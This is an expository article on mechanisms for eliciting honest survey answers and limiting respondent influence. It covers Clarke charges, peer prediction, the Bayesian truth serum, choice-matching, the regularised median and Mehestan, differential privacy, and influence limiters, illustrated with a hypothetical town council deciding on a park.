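Both findings are right. Dora loses nothing by lying, so even a tiny gain is enough to make her lie, but a tiny payment is enough to stop her. Suppose a gap of $1,000 between actual spending and what she wants is as bad for her as losing $1, and the harm grows with the square of the gap. If she is honest, the average gap is $5,000, which is as bad as losing $25. With 98 respondents, a false yes narrows the average gap to $4,000, which is as bad as losing $16, so lying is worth $9 to her.

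| Respondents | Effect of a false yes on spending | Dora's gain from lying | Total if every respondent would gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | $1,000 | $9.00 | $882 |
| 998 | $100 | $0.99 | $988 |
| 9,998 | $10 | $0.10 | $999 |

The reward each person needs shrinks almost to nothing, but the total the council must spend does not. When the possible facts form a fixed, finite list, however, McLean and Postlewaite prove that the total also tends to zero as more people take part. With enough independent evidence, the council becomes almost certain which of the possible facts is true, and the chance that one more answer matters falls exponentially. If the unknown is instead an average that can take any value, as in the pooling formula, the effect of one answer on the estimate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of respondents, and the theorem does not guarantee that the total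 will tend to zero.

In the town, with only ten respondents, nobody is informationally small to begin with.

The reward also requires the council to know what each answer should lead a respondent to expect from the others. Hellwig considers it highly implausible that whoever designs the payments will have such information about people's beliefs. Critical-value charges don't require it. He also shows that getting honest answers would cost nothing in an imaginary population so large that no single person has any effect, though nobody there would gain by either lying or telling the truth.

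### Where the money goes

Clarke's charges leave the council with money that it can't simply hand back to the respondents. If Ella gets back part of what she pays, her charge no longer equals her critical value. Nath and Sandholm prove that when there are at least three options, any rule that uses no chance, treats all options alike, is strategyproof and leaves no money over must ignore the answer of at least one person, who receives whatever the others pay.

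Surveys already leave most people out. Gary-Bobo and Jaaidane (2000), in *Polling mechanisms and the demand revelation problem*, proposed asking a random sample, applying Groves-type payments to its members, and giving any surplus to the people outside it. If Ella pays $30, each of the 990 unsampled residents gets about 3 cents. Telling the truth remains a dominant strategy, no money is wasted, and the decision is close to the best one if the population is large. The council doesn't need to know how people's values are distributed. Because the charges go to other residents, much of the reason for Green and Laffont's tiny samples also disappears.

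Even so, such payments are rarely practical. *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, an article in Public Choice, lists five problems: the surplus is wasted, and the payments can bankrupt some people, may be unstable over time, let some people manipulate the outcome, and are vulnerable to groups that coordinate their answers.

A simpler obstacle for pollsters is that people can decline to answer. Someone who expects $5 for filling in a questionnaire won't welcome a $30 bill, and the people with the strongest views are the most likely to get one. If they stay away, the sample becomes less representative. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) presents strategyproof schemes for large groups that balance the budget and leave nobody worse off for having taken part. The decision comes close to the best possible one as the number of participants grows. The economist Britz describes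 a scheme that instead rewards members of a sample group with a tax privilege, under conditions that give them a reason to reveal what they know before everyone votes. A polling company can't offer tax privileges as a government could.

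## Paying respondents by comparing their answers with those of others

The council could pay people for honest answers instead of charging them for changing the decision. Because it can't check what the park is worth to Ella, it would compare her answer with other people's. *Peer prediction* means paying for an answer according to how it compares statistically with the answers of others. The small rewards that McLean and Postlewaite add to Clarke's charges are an example.

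Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods and advises against using them where someone can verify the truth. A weather forecaster who is paid for accuracy does best by being honest, whatever other forecasters say. Peer prediction can't guarantee this, because each payment depends on other people's answers. At most, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each respondent if the others are honest too.

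### Payment for agreement

The simplest rule pays a respondent a fixed bonus if her answer matches that of another respondent chosen at random. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game that rewarded pairs of players for giving an image the same label. The rule encourages honesty only if each person thinks her true answer is also the one someone else is most likely to give. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because few others would know the species. Platforms that mark down raters who disagree with the final result create a similar incentive.

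Suppose the council asks ten residents whether they would use the park. Finn would, and he thinks another respondent will say yes with probability 0.7. If he earns $1 for matching that respondent's answer, he expects 70 cents from saying yes and 30 cents from saying no, so honesty is worth 40 cents more than lying.

But Finn also rents out parking spaces on the site and would lose $100 if the council built there. If his "no" has a 1 percent chance of stopping the park, lying is worth $1 to him, so the 40 cents won't keep him honest. A bonus of *b* dollars makes honesty worth 0.4*b* more than lying, so it must exceed $2.50. In general, if *p* is the probability that another respondent gives the answer that is true for him, honesty pays only if

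bonus > (chance that the lie decides the outcome) × (stake) / (2*p* − 1).

| Finn's estimate of *p* | Bonus needed against a 1% chance of saving $100 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.25 |
| 0.7 | $2.50 |
| 0.6 | $5.00 |
| 0.51 | $50.00 |
| 0.5 or less | No bonus is enough |

A 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome is too low for a survey of ten people. Suppose the council builds if at least six say yes, and Finn thinks the other nine answer independently. His answer decides the outcome if exactly five of them say yes, which has a probability of about 17 percent. The bonus must then exceed $42.88, and the council has to offer it to all ten respondents because it doesn't know which ones have a stake.

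The standard theorems avoid this problem by assuming that a respondent, in Lehmann's words, "does not care what the principal does with the information provided". This assumption is reasonable for people who label images for a fee, but it fails when the answers determine what a council believes about 990 other people and what it builds for them. The council may not know how large the respondents' stakes are, since some, like the shopkeeper's, depend on later decisions.

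### Scoring the prediction behind an answer

Paying respondents for agreeing with others can give people with unusual experiences a reason to misreport them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which half of all products are good. Buyers like a good product 85 percent of the time and a bad one 45 percent of the time. A buyer who dislikes a product should suspect that it is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54 percent chance of liking it. If she earns a bonus for matching the next buyer's answer, she is more likely to get it by saying that she liked the product.

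Under their method, the organiser uses a buyer's report to predict another buyer's report and pays her according to the prediction's accuracy. If she says she disliked the product, the organiser predicts a 54 percent chance that the other buyer will report liking it. If she says she liked it, the prediction is 71 percent. The payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives people their highest expected score when the prediction matches what they believe. One such rule is the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the other buyer's actual report. A buyer who disliked the product believes that 54 percent is right, so she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and about 0.07 less if she lies. The organiser can add a constant to make every payment positive.

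Miller and colleagues assume that the buyers and the organiser start with the same beliefs about how common good products are and how buyers react to them, and that different experiences lead to different predictions. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium, so anyone who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less. A buyer who knows something that the organiser doesn't may still distort her report to get a better prediction, so Miller and colleagues suggest asking for such knowledge separately. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang and Chen note in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that earlier methods work only for a restricted set of belief structures.

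The main theorem assumes that raters gain nothing from the report itself, but Miller and colleagues also consider conflicts of interest, such as a restaurant owner's friends reviewing the food. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number makes honesty worth more than any outside gain up to a chosen limit. In the example, at $1 per point, honesty is worth only 7 cents to the unhappy buyer. The organiser would have to pay about $14.50 per point to outweigh an outside gain of $1.

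### The Bayesian truth serum

The council may not know what residents believe about one another. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, solves this by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? Someone who gives answer *k* receives the score

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 30 percent of respondents say they would use the park and the average prediction was 20 percent, a yes scores ln(30/20), or 0.41. If the average prediction for no was 80 percent, a no scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. The minority answer earns more because it is more common than people expected.

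Honesty raises a respondent's expected score because people treat their own taste as evidence about others. A resident who would use the park expects more users than a resident who wouldn't. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which includes the guesses of non-users. Prelec proves that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in a minority, provided the others are honest. The proof requires a large sample, shared starting beliefs, and the same expectations among people who give the same answer. Lehmann points out that in published data, respondents often start with very different beliefs. Later versions of the method work with as few as two or three people.

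Almost nobody could work out these scores while filling in a form. Most experiments have simply told participants that honesty maximises their payment, which may be false if other people lie. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to pay donated 44 percent of their earnings. Those asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent, but those who were also told that honesty would maximise their payment said 47 percent. In a study by Barrage and Lee, the same kind of statement lowered hypothetical votes for a donation from 81 percent to 66 percent, still well above the 40 percent who voted for it when the money was real.

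Weaver and Prelec also paid people a small amount for every name they claimed to recognise, although some of the names were invented. This led to many more false claims, but telling people that honesty pays removed almost all of the increase. These results show that people respond to a promise they trust. They are weaker evidence that people respond to the scoring formula, although participants in another of the experiments became more accurate after seeing only their scores.

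### Using several questions at once

*Multi-task* methods use a respondent's answers to several similar questions to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance. Suppose the council asks about many small projects, each respondent says yes to half of them, and any two respondents agree on 70 percent. The council pays Ella $1 if she and another respondent give the same answer about one project. It takes away $1 if her answer on a second project matches the other respondent's answer on a third.

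If both are honest, Ella expects to earn 70 − 50 = 20 cents. If both say yes to everything, their answers always match, whether they are about the same project or different ones, so they expect to earn nothing. The same is true if they answer at random.

Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach for yes-or-no questions in 2013. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues proposed correlated agreement, which extends it to questions with more than two possible answers by rewarding any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) interprets such payments as an estimate of the mutual information between two people's reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. Distorting or randomising a report can't increase this mutual information.

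Under correlated agreement, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. However, Zhang and Schoenebeck, in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, point out that such guarantees assume people use the same strategy on every question. This rules out, for example, being honest about playgrounds while lying about car parks, which someone with a stake only in the car parks has an obvious reason to do.

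### When respondents care about the result

*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) drops the assumption that respondents have no stake in the survey's result. Suppose 40 clients of a web service report whether its performance was good or bad, and each receives a refund of $100 times the share who say "bad". Each client can add $2.50 to her own refund by saying "bad", so without other payments they all do.

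Goel and colleagues add a payment called the *peer truth serum*. If a client's answer matches that of another client chosen at random, she receives α × (1/*s* − 1), where *s* is the share of reports on similar services that give the same answer. If it doesn't match, she pays α. She therefore earns more for matching on a rare answer than on a common one.

Say 80 percent of reports on similar services are "good", and a client who had good service thinks that another client did too with probability 0.9. If α is $4, matching on "good" earns $1 and matching on "bad" earns $16. She expects to gain 50 cents by telling the truth and to lose $2 by lying. The difference is $2.50, exactly what the lie adds to her refund, so α must be above $4. In general, if *R* is the largest possible refund and *n* the number of clients, honesty is a strict equilibrium if

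α > *R* / (*nδ*),

where *δ* measures how strongly a client's own experience changes what she expects others to report.

The bonuses can cost the service little. It pays $4,000 in refunds if everyone lies, compared with $800 in refunds and about $80 in bonuses if everyone is honest. With ten times as many clients, the bonus per person would be a tenth as large, so total bonuses would still be about $80. In simulations based on real measurements of 5,825 web services, the savings came close to the maximum with about 40 clients per service.

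It is still an equilibrium for everyone to say "bad", and it pays the clients $100 each instead of about $22. Goel and colleagues prove that as long as this lying equilibrium exists, no payment scheme can make the honest equilibrium pay clients more without costing the platform more than the full refunds. They can remove the lying equilibrium if clients believe that some of the others are honest, even if nobody knows who, but this requires larger payments. If one client in ten is honest and the rest say "bad", α has to rise from $4 to about $18.40.

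The peer truth serum also depends on what clients believe. According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), it gives them a reason to report truthfully when they share a starting belief close to the published shares and each experience raises the probability of the matching report proportionally more than that of any other. Goel and colleagues analyse only cases where everyone's stake in the outcome favours the same lie. In the town, Finn wants a "no" while other residents want a "yes". The refund also grows smoothly with each report, whereas the council either builds the park or doesn't. Goel and colleagues note that thresholds lead to different results, and they leave opposing interests to future work.

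Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024), in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, let respondents bet on one another's answers instead. Each person buys or sells an asset worth one cent for every percent of people who answer "yes". If the price is 35 cents and 60 percent say yes, buyers gain 25 cents and sellers lose 25. Lehmann reports that their model treats what a person could gain by lying as a loss from answering honestly, and that larger rewards make people more truthful. Outside gains also reduce the effort people put into finding out the truth. In one experiment, betting raised the number of people who admitted to breaking infectious-disease rules by 10 percent, which suggests that it partly overcame their embarrassment. Respondents who bet also said they understood the task less well.

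*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) derives a payment threshold for agents that interact repeatedly. Payments above it deter false reports if the reports don't affect the agents' later behaviour. This condition would be hard to meet in a town that publishes its survey results and uses them again the next year.

### Empty answers and matching lies

When people are paid for agreeing with each other, nobody can gain by being the only honest person if everyone else gives the same answer regardless of the truth. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested the scoring-rule method by having workers recruited online play a simple version many times. The workers soon settled on false answers that paid better than honesty, while a group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann adds that the experiment made coordination unusually easy, and that it favoured the flat fee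 because honesty took no effort.

Designers have tried to make such agreements unprofitable. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) chooses the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. Multi-task methods pay nothing for saying yes to everything, but people can still profit by coordinating on something irrelevant. Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the projects have names beginning with A to M, and everyone says yes to those and no to the rest. Their answers always match on the same project and match half the time on different projects, so they earn 50 cents instead of the 20 cents they would earn by answering honestly.

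Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, give the example of translators who all choose the word that sounds most like the original. They prove that any system that judges workers only by their agreement has an equilibrium in which everyone reports such a shared prejudice. The system can't detect this, because honest people could produce the same pattern of answers. A small set of trusted answers fixes the problem. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that, for a broad class of methods, simply checking some answers against the truth requires fewer checks than combining checks with peer prediction. The council could check whether someone rents or owns, but it has no trusted record of how much Ella would enjoy a park.

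A group doesn't need to include everyone. Suppose some of the other respondents have agreed to say no, and each of the rest says yes with probability 0.7. If the group makes up more than two-sevenths (about 29 percent) of the other respondents, one chosen at random is more likely to say no than yes. The bonus for agreement then gives Finn a further reason to lie, and a larger bonus strengthens that reason.

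Matching people at random makes it harder for small groups to exploit the payments. Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, splits respondents into groups and rewards each group if its median answer is close to another group's. Karger and colleagues tested a version with 1,284 participants and found that it produced better forecasts than a flat fee did. But the participants had to predict the answers of a separate team of expert forecasters, so the result doesn't show how well the method would resist collusion between ordinary groups.

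### A field test of choice-matching

*Choice-matching*, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a second question with real consequences. A respondent's payoff depends partly on how people who gave the same answer to the main question answered the second one. If people who agree on the main question also tend to agree on the second, a respondent does best by answering the main question truthfully.

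Zawojska and Krawczyk tried this in early 2021 with residents of Warsaw aged up to 40, recruited from a university's panel. They first asked each person to split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests, and said they would carry out three people's choices. They then asked each person the most they would pay in extra tax every year for five years to put solar panels in the city's public spaces.

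Before the solar question, the researchers told a random half of the participants about an additional draw. For three more people, the split would be the average chosen by respondents who had named a similar amount for solar panels. Someone who exaggerated her support for the panels would therefore risk giving more to the forest than she wanted. The researchers dropped the six fastest responses, leaving 195.

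| | Ordinary survey | Choice-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount for solar panels | 198 zloty | 300 zloty |
| Median amount | 100 zloty | 120 zloty |
| Correlation between solar and forest amounts | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| "Definitely" understood the instructions | 81% | 58% |

The amounts were significantly higher under choice-matching, and regressions that allowed for the many zeros put the average difference at 84 to 88 zloty. Zawojska and Krawczyk think people in ordinary open-ended surveys understate what they would pay, so they interpret the higher amounts as more truthful. An earlier study of a different truth-inducing design also found higher amounts. But nobody knows the participants' true values, so the experiment shows that choice-matching changed the answers but can't show whether it made them more honest.

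The correlation that is supposed to reward honesty was weak, and the incentive to be honest depends on whether participants expected it. In a follow-up survey of 166 other people from the panel, only 50 to 54 percent thought that those who gave more to the forest would also pay more for solar panels, while 25 to 29 percent expected the opposite. Lehmann, commenting on an earlier version of the study, also found a way to exploit the design. Someone who wants as many trees as possible could name a low amount for solar panels and give all 1,000 zloty to the forest, which would raise the average donation in the low group.

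The solar project was hypothetical, so the experiment didn't test whether choice-matching works when respondents have a stake in the result. The incentive to answer truthfully was also small. A participant had about a 3 percent chance of being chosen in the additional draw, so even if a false answer moved her split 200 zloty away from the one she wanted, the expected cost was only about 6 zloty. A resident who expected the city to act on the survey could easily have had more than that to gain by exaggerating.

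### Paying for data by its effect on a model

A buyer of data can also pay for each answer according to how much it improves a model. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, make the payment proportional to

(error on test data without the answer) − (error on test data with it).

They call this difference the answer's influence, though it measures a change in the model's error, not in anyone's imputed preference. They prove that a supplier maximises her expected payment by being honest if her observations are right on average and all other suppliers are truthful. They also assume that suppliers care only about the payment and the effort of collecting the data.

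If the others lie, a lie that cancels theirs out can pay better than the truth. Suppose the council estimates the average value of the park from ten answers and tests the estimate against a separate, honest sample with an average of $10. Nine respondents exaggerate, and their answers average $20. Ella's true value is $10, but if she reports it, the estimate only falls to $19. If she reports −$80, the estimate is exactly $10 and she earns the largest possible payment.

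An honest test sample at least prevents a group of liars from profiting by copying one another. But a council that had one could use it to decide about the park. Without one, it has to test the model on answers from the same respondents, and lies that resemble other lies can then look accurate. Richardson and colleagues calculate that truthful answers earn more than uninformed ones only if the truthful share is above

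1/2 + (*E*ₜ − *E*ᵤ) / (2*r*),

where *E*ₜ and *E*ᵤ are the average squared errors that remain when a model fits only truthful or only uninformed answers, and *r* is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If both kinds of answer are equally noisy, a majority must be truthful. Lies are often less noisy than the truth, because people can all write the same number. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of $50 and every liar writes a figure $100 above the true average. Then truthful answers earn more only if they make up over 62.5 percent of the total. If the liars write a figure only $50 too high, no share of truthful answers is enough.

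## Limiting how much any one respondent can change

Payments are meant to give respondents a reason to tell the truth. A council can instead accept that some answers will be false and combine all the answers in a way that limits the harm a limited number of false ones can do. Statisticians call this *robust aggregation*. It also protects against people no payment would sway, such as careless respondents and those who only want to wreck the estimate.

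The classic measure of robustness is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the answers that someone would have to replace to push the result as far as they like. For the mean of five answers it is one in five, because a single large enough number can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is three in five. In the earlier budget example, the answers were 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If liars replace the 2 and the 3 with a million each, the median only rises to 9, which an honest resident asked for. If they also replace the 5 with a million, the median rises to a million. With many answers, the median's breakdown point is close to one half. No rule can do better if its result always rises by $1 when every answer does.

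### When few people score each item

Suppose the council collects 300 ideas for the site and lets residents score as many or as few as they like. Hundreds take part, but only one scores the idea of a motocross track, and he gives it 10. The mean and the median are then both 10, so using the median doesn't limit his influence on that idea's score.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study votes in which most users never see most items, as is normal on large platforms. An attacker can then pick items that no honest user has scored. Allouah and colleagues cite research in which one type of recommender system showed a chosen item a hundred times more often when fake profiles made up 1 percent of users.

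The median can also jump when many people answer. Suppose 50 residents score an idea 0 and 50 score it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to zero, so the idea gets 0. If one more resident reports 10, the idea gets 10.

*Lipschitz resilience* requires that removing any one respondent changes each output by at most a fixed amount *L*. A group of 20 malicious respondents can then move a score by at most 20*L*, however few honest people have scored the item. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition for any value of *L*.

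### The regularised median

Their basic rule does meet it. The score of an item is the number *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ|*z* − *θ*ₙ|,

where *θ*ₙ is the score from respondent *n* and the sum covers everyone who scored the item. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each respondent pulls the result towards their own answer with a force of 1, however far away it is, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. The result settles where the forces balance, so if everyone's answer is above it, *z* equals *L* times the number of respondents.

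With *L* = 0.1, one respondent who reports 10 moves the score from 0 to 0.1, and 20 such respondents move it to 2. Reporting 1,000 instead of 10 would not move the score any further.

| Respondents, all reporting 10 | Ordinary median | Regularised median (*L* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 |

The rule limits honest people just as much. If 20 residents sincerely think an idea deserves 10, it gets 2, and it reaches 10 only when 100 people agree. But enough honest answers can cancel out the false ones. If 30 residents report 3 and 20 liars report 10, the score is 3, the same as it would be without the liars.

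A strong prior guess also pulls scores toward it, but it doesn't limit how much one respondent can change them. Under the earlier pooling formula, a respondent who writes a number 100 times larger moves the estimate 100 times further. Under the regularised median, changing one answer can't move the score by more than 2*L*, for example from −0.1 to 0.1.

The regularised median is also one of Moulin's strategyproof medians, in which the council adds fixed values to the reported ones before taking the median. For three respondents and *L* = 0.1, it is the median of their answers and the numbers −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A respondent who cares only about this item's score, and wants it as close as possible to her favourite value, therefore does best to report that value.

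### Putting different people's scores on one scale

People also use scales differently. One reviewer's 6 may mean the same as another's 9, and if each person scores only a few items, an item's result may depend on who scored it. Allouah and colleagues want a rule to pass a minimal test called *sparse unanimity*. Suppose everyone has the same underlying opinions, but each person stretches and shifts them in their own way and reports only some of them. The rule must recover the shared opinions, apart from the choice of scale, if every item has enough scores and, for every two respondents, there is a pair of items that both scored and that each scored differently from one another.

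The obvious solution, converting each person's scores separately so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, can fail badly. Suppose idea 1 deserves a score of 1, idea 2 a score of 2, and so on up to idea 300, and each resident scores ideas 1 and 2 and one other. The other idea is always that resident's favourite, so it converts to 1 whether it is idea 3 or idea 300. Allouah and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods for converting each person's scores without using anyone else's fails the test.

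Their algorithm, *Mehestan* (named after an early Asian proto-parliament), starts with the same conversion but then compares people. Suppose half the residents answer like Gina and half like Hugo:

| | Idea 1 | Idea 2 | Idea 3 | Idea 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gina reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Hugo reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Gina, converted | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
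| Hugo, converted | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Gina, after comparison | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Hugo, after comparison | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Gina and Hugo both scored ideas 2 and 3. After conversion, the gap between these ideas is 0.67 for both people, so the algorithm doesn't need to stretch or shrink their scores. If the gaps had differed, it would have used their ratio to do so. But Hugo's scores for these two ideas are 0.33 lower than Gina's, so the algorithm lowers all of Gina's scores by 0.17 and raises all of Hugo's by the same amount. The gaps between the four ideas are now 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, in the same proportions as in the shared opinion. Finally, the algorithm takes the regularised median for each idea.

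A malicious respondent could try to exploit these comparisons by inventing scores that shrink Gina's scale until she seems almost indifferent between the ideas. This would change the preferences attributed to her without changing her answers. The algorithm therefore uses a *clipped mean* to combine the comparisons. This takes a regularised median, moves any value too far from it to the edge of an allowed range, and averages the results. The range widens as more people take part, so with enough respondents the result is the ordinary mean. If *L* = 0.1 and all values lie between −10 and 10, 800 respondents are enough. Mehestan runs each step with a limit of *L*/7, which keeps a respondent's total effect on any score within *L*.

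Mehestan passes the unanimity test if the number of people who score each item is at least

(8/*L*) × (largest gap between two items ÷ smallest gap)².

In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with *L* = 0.1 each of the four ideas needs 1,280 scores. Halving *L* halves the damage one liar can do but doubles the number of scores needed. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule is guaranteed to recover opinions that only a majority shares.

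The simulations of Mehestan used 150 voters and 300 items. The honest voters shared the same opinions but expressed them on different scales. Half of them never scored the best items, and the other half never scored the worst. The plain median failed to recover the shared opinions. Mehestan did well when voters scored enough items. When they scored very few, converting each person's scores and taking the median worked better, because too few pairs of voters had scored items in common. Setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some voters were malicious. Without a limit on influence, Mehestan did poorly when some voters were malicious, because those voters could distort everyone's scales.

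Encouragingly, the method worked in the test with malicious voters even though each item had only about a dozen honest scores, far fewer than the guarantee requires. But the attackers all submitted the same random scores, and an attacker who knew the algorithm might do more damage. The researchers also measured success by correlation with the true scores, which doesn't measure how far the limit pulls all scores towards zero. They leave open whether the full algorithm is strategyproof.

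### From small influence to honest answers

Limiting influence may also make people more honest, by the following argument:

1. One answer can change the result only slightly.
2. A slight change in the result makes only a slight difference to the respondent.
3. So a respondent can gain only slightly by lying.
4. Telling the truth has some small advantage of its own.
5. If this advantage is larger than the gain from lying, respondents do best to be honest.

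Lipschitz resilience guarantees that one answer changes a score only slightly, but even a slight change can matter a lot to a respondent. Suppose the council builds anything that scores above 2, and the motocross track stands at 1.95. One more high rating gets it built, so a neighbour who would lose $10,000 from the noise has as much reason to lie as under any other rule. The guarantee does more to discourage lying when the outcome changes gradually with the score, as Dora's park budget did.

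Respondents may prefer to answer honestly because working out a useful lie takes effort and many people dislike lying. The council could also add a small reward for honesty, of the kind that peer prediction offers. Even a mild dislike of lying would outweigh the 10 cents that Dora could gain in a poll of 9,998 people. But Ella's small influence also gave her less reason to find out what the park was worth to her, so a council that makes lying pointless may get careless answers instead of honest ones.

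### Differential privacy

The problem with thresholds disappears if the council decides partly by chance. A rule is *ε-differentially private* if changing one answer changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. Computer scientists devised this condition to stop published results from revealing individual data. McSherry and Talwar (2007) realised in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that the condition also limits how much people can gain by lying.

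Suppose the worst result is worth 0 to a respondent and the best is worth 1. Her expected benefit is the value of each result times its probability, added up. A lie can raise each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can't raise the total by more than that factor either. She therefore gains at most

e^ε − 1,

which is less than 2ε if ε is below 1. The rule is approximately strategyproof, whatever the others answer.

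McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* turns many ordinary rules into private ones. The council gives each option a score that no single answer can change by more than 1, such as its number of votes, and draws an option with probability proportional to

exp(ε × score / 2).

With ε = 0.1, a clear majority decides the matter in a large survey but hardly counts in a small one:

| Respondents, 60% in favour | Chance that the council builds the park |
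|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

Finn would lose $100 in parking income if the council built the park, but he can change the probability that it is built by at most 2.5 percentage points, so lying is worth at most $2.50 to him. This rule makes the town's decision close to a coin toss, but it lowers the bonus for agreement needed to keep him honest from about $43, under the earlier rule that required six yes votes out of ten, to about $6.

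The council can also make a Lipschitz-resilient score private by adding random noise. With *L* = 0.1, replacing the truth with a lie shifts the score by at most 0.2. Noise with an average size of 2, drawn from a suitable distribution, then limits the factor to e^0.1. That much noise would swamp the scores of most ideas with only a few supporters.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) points out that the bound holds however a respondent values the results. It therefore covers the shopkeeper, who cares only about what the council will infer about his neighbours next year. Nissim and Xiao explain in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that the bound applies to later consequences even if nobody knows yet what they will be. But it covers only consequences that follow from the private result. If the council keeps the original answers and analyses them again next year, the shopkeeper can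 gain more by lying.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that the bound makes every answer almost equally good for the respondent, so telling the truth has no particular advantage over lying. Sometimes a lie is even slightly better than the truth, whatever the other respondents do.

Small lies by many respondents can still change the result. Suppose the council asks all 1,000 residents to value the park between −$100 and $100. It decides using the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1, and the score for building is the sum of the answers divided by 200. If 600 residents would lose $10 each and 400 would gain $40 each, honest answers give the park a 92 percent chance of being built. If everyone else is honest, a supporter who writes $100 instead of $40 gains about 4 cents on average, and an opponent who writes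 −$100 instead of −$10 gains less than 2 cents. If everyone exaggerates this way, the chance falls below 1 percent, although the park would raise social welfare.

Nissim and colleagues solve this by occasionally using a different rule that punishes lies. In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes and then lets each person attend their favourite of the two. Usually it draws a pair of programmes with probabilities that favour those that benefit people most. Once in a while it picks a pair completely at random and assigns each person to the one they said they preferred. Someone who lied about their ranking may then end up in the wrong programme. Honesty is strictly best if

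(probability of using the second rule) × (expected loss from lying under it) > 2ε.

The gap between the result and the best possible one shrinks roughly like √(ln *n* / *n*) as the number of people *n* grows.

This can require an enormous population. Nissim and Xiao give the example of a seller who asks buyers what a digital product is worth to them and then sets a single price between 1 cent and $1. If the seller sometimes draws the price at random, a buyer who lied may pay too much or miss a bargain, but the expected loss may be as little as $0.00005. If the seller does this 10 percent of the time, their proof that buyers will answer honestly requires an ε below 0.0000025. With an ε that small, even when the price isn't drawn at random, their formula guarantees only that revenue is within about $5.5 million of the maximum with 90 percent probability, which means little unless there are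 many millions of buyers.

The method also needs a result that affects each person according to their own answer. For example, the council could sometimes build a park that only the people who said yes can use, and charge only them for it. That would deter Finn's neighbours from lying about how much they want a park, but it wouldn't deter the shopkeeper, who doesn't care either way.

### Letting influence grow with a good record

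A fixed limit treats a new account the same as one that has given useful answers for years. Resnick and Sami developed an alternative for recommender systems, which predict what one user will like from other people's ratings. These systems attract manipulation, and some companies paid users of the news site Digg for high ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that the widely used method of relying on the most similar users' ratings is especially vulnerable.

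The *influence limiter*, which Resnick and Sami describe in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, tracks each rater's credit. When someone rates an item, it records how much that rating changed the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, it adjusts the rater's credit according to whether the change made the prediction better or worse. On the next item, a rater can do no more harm than the credit already earned, plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*.

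Suppose *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, so each new account can do 0.01 units of harm. If its ratings improve the predictions by 0.05 units, it can do up to 0.06 units of harm on the next item, so its net harm is still at most 0.01. An attacker with 100 fake accounts can therefore do at most 1 unit of net harm, whatever the share of honest raters. People who want the most influence do best by rating honestly.

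This protection makes the system ignore some of what honest newcomers contribute. The information lost from each of them is at most of the order of log(*n*/*c*), so protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 roughly doubles the bound. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must lose information of this order, because it takes time to distinguish good raters from random guessers. The loss grows with the number of fake accounts the system can withstand, so a system that could withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone.

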